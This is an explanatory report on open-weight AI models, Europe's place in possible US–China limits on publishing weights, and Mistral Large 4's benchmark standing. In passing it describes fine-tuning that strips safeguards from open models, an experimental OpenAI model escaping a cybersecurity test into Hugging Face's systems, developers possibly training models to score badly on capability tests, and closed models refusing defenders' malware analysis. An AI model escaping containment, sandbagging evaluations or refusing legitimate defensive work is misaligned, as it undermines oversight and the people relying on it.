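# European open-weight AI developers and Europe's response to US–China limits on AI releases

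## What are open-weight models, and why does Europe matter to limits on them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the capable ones come from China and some from the United States, but European developers publish them too. The largest European release so far is Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters and was published by the French company Mistral in October 2026. Because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, researchers and officials have begun to discuss release limits, which are rules or pledges not to publish the weights of models above some level of capability or computing effort. As of December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed on such a limit. If they did, its effect would depend partly on developers who answer to neither government, including several in Europe.

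### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. Its parameters, or weights (the terms are mostly interchangeable), are the numbers used in that arithmetic. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the predictions improve. These numbers contain everything the model has learned, and they are stored in ordinary computer files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. It released the model's files to the public on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

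Developers usually upload a model's files to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, where users can download them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a disk from an electronics shop. Running a model of that size takes a server full of specialised chips, but the smallest open-weight models will run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

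With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests to the model there. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights, but the company has not released its training data. OLMo, from the American non-profit institute Ai2, and Switzerland's Apertus are fully open, which means that their data, training code and documentation are also public and others could in principle rebuild them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, some of which differ by licence. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licences. A model whose licence forbids some uses is still open-weight, because its weights are public.

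Companies and journalists often call all of these models "open source", a loose term whose meaning is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this concession is contested. The dispute matters little for limits on releases, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it.

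### What publication changes

A company can roll back a closed model or release its weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which it published with open weights a few months later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two releases and puts gpt-oss-120b's downloads at over three million a month. If Hugging Face deleted the files, that would stop many casual users from getting the model, but existing copies would still work and their owners could post them elsewhere.

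Safeguards are also weaker on open-weight models. Some are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out, and users who run the model on their own hardware can leave them off. Others are behaviors that the developer trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Further training on a fairly small set of examples, known as fine-tuning, can remove these. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models circulate in versions fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning will undo the protections of any model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

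The most promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for a tamperer to restore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that such filtering resists hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues describe one attempt on gpt-oss that failed, and they doubt that filtering can separate skills as closely linked as attacking and defending computer systems.

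Third, a company that publishes its weights loses most of its ability to find out who is using the model and for what. If it served a closed model instead, it could check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off. And if it finds a flaw in the published weights and issues a corrected version, nobody has to install it.

The danger depends on the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that even the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in capability that they should not share one risk category, and most open models would presumably fall well below any limit governments might set. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes money and skill, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They also leave loss of human control out of their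 list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so they have a stake in the question, although they write bluntly about misuse.

### The case for publishing

Supporters reply that this also benefits users, because if the developer cannot take a model back, neither can the developer's government. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The company switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). DW reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The US government lifted it within three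 weeks, Zafar (2026) reported on 1 July in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. A European hospital running a downloaded model could have kept using it throughout. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, judges that the episode increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI it depends on.

Independence from suppliers is also central to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's open letter of 24 July. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The signatories argue that open weights let customers avoid dependence on one provider, keep control of their data and adapt a model to their needs. They add that outside scrutiny will find flaws that a closed developer might miss or hide. They concede that developers cannot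 control weights once they are published. Many signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that open models need, which is a reason to read the letter as advocacy, but some of its claims have independent support. Certain kinds of safety research, especially the study of a model's internal workings, require access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making such work possible on a model close to the most capable of its time.

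At least one good example supports the claim about defence. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, but the commercial American models it tried first refused to handle some of the malicious code. It turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can hinder the people they are supposed to protect, though it does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

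The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europeans who download Chinese models may be exchanging one dependency for another. A downloaded copy keeps working, but its user still relies on the original developer for the next version. This is one reason some Europeans want open models of their own, which gives them a stake in any rule about who may publish which models.

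### The third-country problem

Suppose that two states, A and B, agree that their developers will not publish the weights of any model above a certain level. A developer in a third country, C, which is not a party to the agreement, then trains a model above that level and posts the files. People in all three countries can download it the same day, including those the agreement was meant to keep it from. A and B have kept the agreement, but the capability is still public, and their developers have left the market for strong open models to the developer in C.

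A and B could block the websites that carry the files, but some users get past such blocks. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) that China bans Hugging Face, yet models from Chinese companies account for 41 percent of its downloads. That figure covers models leaving China, not entering it, so it is only indirect evidence of what a determined user behind a block can obtain. But a single successful download is enough for people inside the border to make more copies.

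This argument is usually about one country acting alone. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. A pact that included China would answer much of that objection, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. But with the two largest sources bound by the pact, new open models would come from third countries, and a developer there that had been one supplier among many could end up publishing the strongest one in the world.

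Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the underlying logic into a small mathematical model. Suppose a developer withholds an AI model, and a group *i* finds an adequate substitute by some other route at an average rate of λᵢ per year. The chance that the group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λᵢt). Publishing at the outset would therefore raise the group's expected capability at time *t* by

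q × e^(−λᵢt),

where q stands for how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders. After one year, if the model is equally useful to both, publication would have added about 0.39q to the attackers and 0.50q to the defenders, since more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. The rate λ is a sum over all the routes open to the group: theft, leaks, imitation of a closed model's outputs, foreign releases. Every additional route makes withholding less effective.

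The rates are assumptions, not measurements, and Commey does not conclude that publishing is best. Amateur attackers with no other route (λ near zero) gain almost all of q from a release, which may outweigh everything else. Commey's model also treats each group's search as independent of the others'. That assumption fits theft better than a release from a third country, which ends the wait for every group at once. After such a release, restraint by A and B no longer delays anyone who has the hardware to run the released model.

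This argument assumes that a developer in C can reach the level and is willing to publish its model. If the best developer in C is a year behind, the limit delays publication by a year, which may be worth having because defenders can use the time to repair software or prepare in other ways. A developer in C may also prefer to keep its best model closed and sell access to it, or its government may forbid publication. The argument is weakest when the level is set at the frontier, which few developers can reach, and grows stronger as the level is lowered or others catch up.

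### Training compute

Any such level needs a unit. Capability is the obvious one, but it is hard to measure and a developer cannot measure it before the model exists. Rule-makers have therefore often turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. A rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

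Tokens are the pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words, on which the model trains. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 6 in the formula covers both the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes roughly two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter for each token. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about four. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP, as does a model half the size trained on twice as much text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those, so a headline figure of a trillion parameters can greatly overstate the compute.

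Compute is a rough guide to capability because models improve fairly predictably as compute increases. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the error in predicting text fell by about 12 percent for each tenfold increase in compute (a power law with an exponent of 0.057). But this pattern holds for models built in similar ways. Better data or methods produce more capability from the same compute, so a fixed compute limit permits stronger models every year.

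### Which Europe?

No single party could sign or refuse a release limit for all of Europe. The European Union makes common rules for its market of 27 countries. One of these rules, the AI Act, attaches extra duties to models above a compute threshold. But under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and governments could well defend or oppose a limit on the most capable models on those grounds. Because Mistral is a French company, the French government has a say that the EU cannot simply override.

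A promise by the European Union to respect a limit agreed between the United States and China would not bind Switzerland or the United Kingdom domestically. Switzerland, the home of Apertus, belongs neither to the Union nor to the European Economic Area, the wider zone that adopts most of the Union's market law. The United Kingdom left the Union in 2020 and has its own AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute estimated, as Hedlin quotes, that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the Union joined a US–China limit and Switzerland did not, the third-country problem would reappear within Europe, with Switzerland in the place of C.

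## What have the US and China agreed so far?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two governments have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, and US officials describe an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. None of this limits what a developer may publish. The only text on open models that both governments have joined is a July statement by Asia-Pacific ministers, which encourages countries to support such models.

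Most of the evidence comes from readouts and fact sheets, which are not treaties. Each government writes them to summarise a meeting for its own purposes, so where the American and Chinese versions differ, it is safest to count as agreed only what appears in both.

### The meetings of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 talks were civil but produced no joint statement, project or rule, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and the US government was unenthusiastic about resuming them once Trump returned to office.

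Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards he told reporters, "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." He was more doubtful in an interview with Fox News, where he said it was hard to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing.

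Accounts of what the Beijing meeting produced differ. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported on 15 May that the two sides had agreed to set shared guardrails for advanced models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days later, covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but not AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the firmest result, the leaders' agreement to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments.

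That month, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Taken literally, that aim rules out publishing model weights, since criminal groups could download them too. However, Bessent had just been discussing the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are closed, so an outsider would have to steal them. The outcomes that China published in September include no such protocol.

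In July, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Chengdu, China. APEC's 21 members include the United States and China, but not Britain, Switzerland or any EU country. In a statement that APEC (2026) published on 23 July, the ministers encourage members to support open-source work that comes with "strong security assurance through development and deployment", while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. A separate APEC forum on AI repeated the ministers' sentence on open-source work the next day.

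A government that wanted to limit open releases could use that phrase to argue that the most dangerous models fail the condition. A developer can test a model thoroughly before publishing it, but can give little assurance about deployment once strangers are running copies with the safeguards removed. However, the ministers did not define "strong security assurance" or name anyone to judge it. They only "encourage", and they acknowledge that members take different approaches to AI policy. The statement does not oblige any country to support or restrict open models.

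The September summit produced the first written commitments on AI. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives China's account of the results of Xi's state visit. Under the seventh item, the two sides establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet with the same two commitments, but the fact sheet uses "super intelligence" where Xinhua uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it.

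These commitments oblige the two governments to talk and to build a channel, but not to report anything in particular. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Under a definition that broad, the release of a very capable open-weight model might count as an incident, and a government could use the channel to complain about it. But the other government would have no duty to stop the release, which by then would be irreversible.

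Xi wanted to go somewhat further than Trump, at least in words. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. In the readout by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, keep it under human control, and draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. The last point can easily be read as a complaint about American chip controls.

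Within days, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue, "but international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, Stan reports. Kratsios's statement rules out an international body with power over AI releases. It leaves more room for a deal between the two governments that each enforces at home, though the administration would probably avoid calling it regulation.

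The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC leaders' summit. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and promised not to allow it. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The readout also records a decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

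A day later, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. That would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other forces. Xinhua's readout includes only Xi's general statement about human control, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The arrangement concerns how armies use AI, so a country could respect it fully while its companies published every model they trained.

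### Each side's policy on open weights

If the summits have left open weights alone, the two governments' own rules mostly have too.

American policy has been permissive towards open models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply, and its AI Action Plan in July called for a supportive environment for open models.

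US officials also review some advanced models, but they have not released the criteria, ThePrint reports, so it is unclear whether a company would have to submit a model's weights before publishing them. In May Bessent described the companies' cooperation with the government as entirely voluntary. A voluntary review gives officials no power to stop a release, but they may have other powers. In June a Commerce Department order to Anthropic barred foreigners from two closed models, and the concern behind it would apply at least as strongly to weights that any foreigner can download.

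According to another AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies but exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. For now these terms favour the developers who dominate the market for open-weight models. But a new model is not public until someone publishes it. If officials treated that first publication as an export, the developer might need a licence, which the government could refuse even under the simplified process. The draft could therefore give Beijing the means to enforce a limit on releases if it ever wanted one.

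China's larger diplomatic project is a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi proposed in closing remarks at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea (Business Recorder, 2025). Such a body could in principle adopt rules on publishing weights and invite European countries to help write them. Chinese diplomats want the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI and object to a small group of countries setting rules for the rest. That position makes it awkward for Beijing to agree on a limit with Washington alone and then present it to everyone else. American membership in the organization is also hard to imagine, given Kratsios's position.

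### Prospects for a deal

A limit set near the frontier would affect Chinese developers more than American ones. The strongest American models are already closed, so their developers would give up little, whereas Chinese companies use open-weight models to win users abroad. Beijing would presumably want something in return, most obviously access to advanced chips, but Washington has been tightening its restrictions on them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department did so again, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who see the new curbs as a threat to the détente.

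Distrust is another obstacle. In May, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported on a White House memo in which Kratsios alleged that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American AI through "industrial-scale" campaigns. In November, Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead, which he described as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who considers Chinese models dangerous could favour a release limit because it would keep them from circulating, or could doubt that China would honour one.

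The negotiators have not come close to discussing the subject either. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the trade board created in May seems to exclude AI and advanced semiconductors. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that China has not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which lets the United States shape much of it. The centre also warns that rivalry could overshadow the talks.

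Although the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups it created, because they could keep disputes from escalating. Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. As a reason, it cites the escape of an OpenAI agent into Hugging Face's systems, which it says proves that the two countries need to stay in contact. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that both governments want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders, and that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

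These forecasts are about dialogue, however, and a dialogue can go well without producing any limits. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They find that such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends that the incident channel be voluntary and impose no enforceable commitments. If both papers are right, the channel will survive by avoiding demands such as a release limit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but a limit on open weights by then is very unlikely.

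### Three hypothetical designs

A limit could still come later, perhaps after an attack that investigators traced to an open-weight model, and its effect on Europe would depend on its form. The three designs in the table are hypothetical, with illustrative thresholds, and neither government has publicly proposed any of them.

| | Parallel pledges | Binding ceiling | Ceiling with pressure on third countries |
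|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Each government decides for itself which models would give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, or a score above an agreed line on joint tests of dangerous capabilities | Same as the binding ceiling |
| Checking compliance | Each side downloads and tests what the other's developers publish | The same testing, plus compute records that developers file with their own government; a joint commission hears disputes | The same, plus records or test results from developers in third countries |
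| Request to Europe | None, except perhaps an invitation to make a similar pledge | None | A matching rule, or a promise to prevent releases above the ceiling |

All three are easier to check than a limit on training would be. Training happens inside private data centres, and outsiders may never learn of it, but once a model is published, either government can download it within hours and run its own tests. The weak point is that a company could let its weights leak and then plead carelessness, and after an anonymous upload it may be hard to prove who was responsible. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, within about a week of being offered to selected researchers.

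Compute is harder to verify than capability. An inspector can count the parameters in a published file but not the model's training tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens and 10²⁶ after about 170 trillion. If its developer reported 150 trillion tokens but used 200 trillion, an inspector could not tell from the file, so the binding ceiling needs training records. It also needs the capability tests, because better methods will eventually produce dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The testers would have to fine-tune each model before scoring it, because otherwise developers could train a model to do badly on the tests and let users restore the skill later.

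Parallel pledges are the least demanding design and, given the positions described above, the most likely. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. Pledges on open weights could work similarly, and they would be compatible with Kratsios's objection to global governance. But Bush and Gorbachev were giving orders to their own armed forces, whereas a president who pledges that American companies will not publish certain weights needs either their consent or a legal power to stop them. Each side could also set its own threshold too high to restrict much, or change it later without saying so. European developers would remain free to publish, and European governments could treat the pledges as a matter for the US and China alone.

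A binding ceiling would be more credible but harder to achieve. The United States would probably need to pass new legislation or use export-control law to restrict publication, which is untested, and its president has promised not to allow strong regulation. If the two countries agreed on a ceiling anyway, they could send notifications through the incident channel and model the commission on the maritime talks. The agreement would not bind Europe, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. But the third-country problem would arise in full as soon as a European company could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The drafters would also have to decide whether the ceiling applies to a company's releases abroad. If it covered only acts on American or Chinese soil, an American developer might avoid it by publishing from an office in Paris.

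The third design is meant to close that gap. Washington and Beijing would ask other governments to adopt the ceiling and could pressure them to agree. The United States has more ways to apply pressure. It could attach conditions to the sale of advanced chips or cloud services, order American hosting platforms to take files down, or apply its own rules to what foreign firms do outside its territory (extraterritorial control). It might also raise the matter in Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains. China could offer or withhold access to its market. If the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom accepted, they would have to be ready to forbid a release by one of their own developers under a limit they had no part in setting. They would also have to persuade that developer to share training records or submit to tests.

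Both powers would also have to accept something they dislike. Beijing would be imposing a small group's rules on the rest of the world, and Washington would be taking part in something close to global governance. These are serious obstacles, but this is the only one of the three designs that could keep the most capable weights out of circulation once developers elsewhere can produce them. How soon the capability limit would constrain Europe depends on how close its developers, especially Mistral, are to producing such weights.

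## How capable are Mistral's open models?

Mistral's strongest model, Large 4, is roughly ten months behind the best closed models in general ability. Several Chinese open-weight models are also ahead of it, though it is close to the best of them in coding and in finding and repairing software flaws. A release limit set at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would not affect it, but a limit based on tests of hacking ability might.

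### From Mistral 7B to Large 4

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. The company published its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B, later that year and has released others since (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026).

Mistral has not always published its best model, though. According to *Mixtral 8x22B*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Mistral's flagship was open in December 2023, closed in February 2024 (the first Mistral Large) and open again that April. Anyone could download Large 2, released in July 2024, but IntuitionLabs notes that it had a research licence, so commercial users needed a separate agreement. In June 2025 Mistral released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at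 length before answering. It published the small one but kept the stronger Magistral Medium proprietary, according to Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025).

Mistral (2025) released Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use. This made it Mistral's most permissively licensed flagship of recent years. Mistral then tightened its terms again. ConductAtlas reports that Medium 3.5 came out in April 2026 under a modified MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, but Mistral's *Modified MIT License*, written in 2025, gives no rights to companies with revenue above $20 million a month.

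Large 4 has a different licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. Maier explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) that users may download, change and fine-tune the model and use it commercially, but a company must buy a commercial licence to offer it to others as a service. ("Le Chonk", internet slang for a fat cat, is Mistral's nickname for the model.) The restriction protects Mistral's income from hosting. It does little for safety, since a criminal who has the weights is unlikely to obey the licence.

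Mistral's record suggests that it publishes its best weights only when that suits its business. This matters for the third-country problem, which depends on willingness to publish. None of the models is fully open, either. In Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, Mistral scored zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, and the company says on its help pages that it does not discuss its datasets.

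### How Large 4 is built

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. A "dense" model such as Large 2 uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits its largest blocks into many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because training decides what each one responds to, and this seldom matches a human subject such as law or chemistry.

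Large 4 has 128 such experts. Each token passes through four of them, plus a shared one that handles every token, Maier writes. Some reports put the number of active parameters at 52 billion, which includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Either way, each token uses about 5 percent of the model. Large 3 had 675 billion parameters with 41 billion active, so the total has grown by more than half but the active number by only a fifth.

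The saving is in computation, not memory, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token and so has to stay fully loaded. Mistral has also published a quantised version, which stores each parameter less precisely to save space and runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). That hardware is too expensive for a hobbyist, but a medium-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

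### The preview and the released version

Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026. For three weeks customers could use the model only through Mistral's servers, so it was effectively closed. The weights of an improved version appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October.

The main difference was three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives feedback and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Mistral says this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent. It also replaced the preview's two reasoning settings, none and high, with three levels, and made the highest more economical.

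The independent figures confirm the savings but show a much smaller gain in ability. In *Mistral*, a page comparing the company's models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the released version of Large 4 scores 26 on the firm's general index and the preview scores 25. The average cost of a task fell from $4.21 to $2.06, and the time fell from 25 minutes to 15. According to Nolan, open models of similar ability did a task for less than a quarter of the preview's price. If their costs have not changed, Large 4 still costs about twice as much as they do.

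### Scores against Chinese and closed models

The table shows the most informative results. Artificial Analysis runs the two general indexes, for intelligence and cybersecurity, and the coding index, but most of the comparison figures come from charts that Mistral chose to publish.

| Test | Preview | Released version | Chinese open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 (general ability) | 25 | 26 | best at least 32 in October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
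| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding in a terminal) | 28% | 41% | GLM-5.3: 40%; Kimi K3: 21% | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of code changes) | – | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 19.3% | – |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing flaws) | 50% | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 57%; MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 56% | – |
| CyberGym-E2E (reproducing and patching flaws) | 82% | 79% | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 79%; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 76% | near zero for some, which refuse |

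Large 4 is clearly behind in general ability. Artificial Analysis first gave the preview 38 points on an older version of its index. That score tied it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, put it one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and ranked it 64th of 225 models, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (蕃新聞, 2026). Open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were ahead, according to Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026).

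Three weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced the index, and the preview fell to 25. About 60 percent of the new tests are private or have secret answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article by the automated French news service Le Fil IA. The open-weight models may have fallen because developers had tuned them to the old public tests, or because the new index contains more of the long, difficult tasks at which the best closed models excel. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

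According to the same article, the best closed model scored 26 points higher than the best model with published weights. The best closed model scored at least 58, so the best model with published weights scored at least 32, about seven points above the preview. Moonshot already had a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but did not publish its weights until early November, so Large 4 is now probably further behind the best Chinese open-weight model than when it came out.

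Mistral also calls Large 4 the best Western open-weight model. That is plausible, but on the new index the preview tied with Muse Spark Open, Meta's open-weight model, and the released version scores only one point higher.

Mistral's claims about coding are better supported. Large 4 leads its Chinese rivals by one point on Terminal-Bench and by 0.4 points on FrontierCode, which the American company Cognition keeps private, but such small margins mean little. On the Coding Agent Index, which combines several tests, it scored 48 percent, which Mistral calls "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, and used 47 percent fewer tokens per task. In a blind comparison that the data company Surge AI ran with Mistral, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64 percent of prompts and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's on 56 percent, but to Claude Opus 5.5's on only 22 percent. Large 4 has caught up with the Chinese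 models in coding, but closed models remain well ahead.

Mistral's marketing overstates Large 4's results in cybersecurity. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding", but two Chinese models score five and six points higher on Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index. The preview of Large 4 had the highest score of any model on CyberGym-E2E, but the released version scored three points lower and is now tied for first place with Xiaomi's MiMo.

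Mistral acknowledges that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, earn almost no points on CyberGym-E2E because they won't reproduce a vulnerability, so comparing their scores with Mistral's doesn't show which model is more skilled. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that a model that refuses is useless to them. This argument is reasonable, and Hugging Face had this problem in July. But a model that will reproduce a flaw for a defender may also do so for an attacker.

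### How many months behind?

A 32-point difference on an index is easier to interpret when converted into time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is better suited to this because it covers several years. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks to estimate how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. This puts old and new models on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

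A model's lag is then the time between its release and the release of the first model to reach the same score:

| Mistral model | Released | ECI score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
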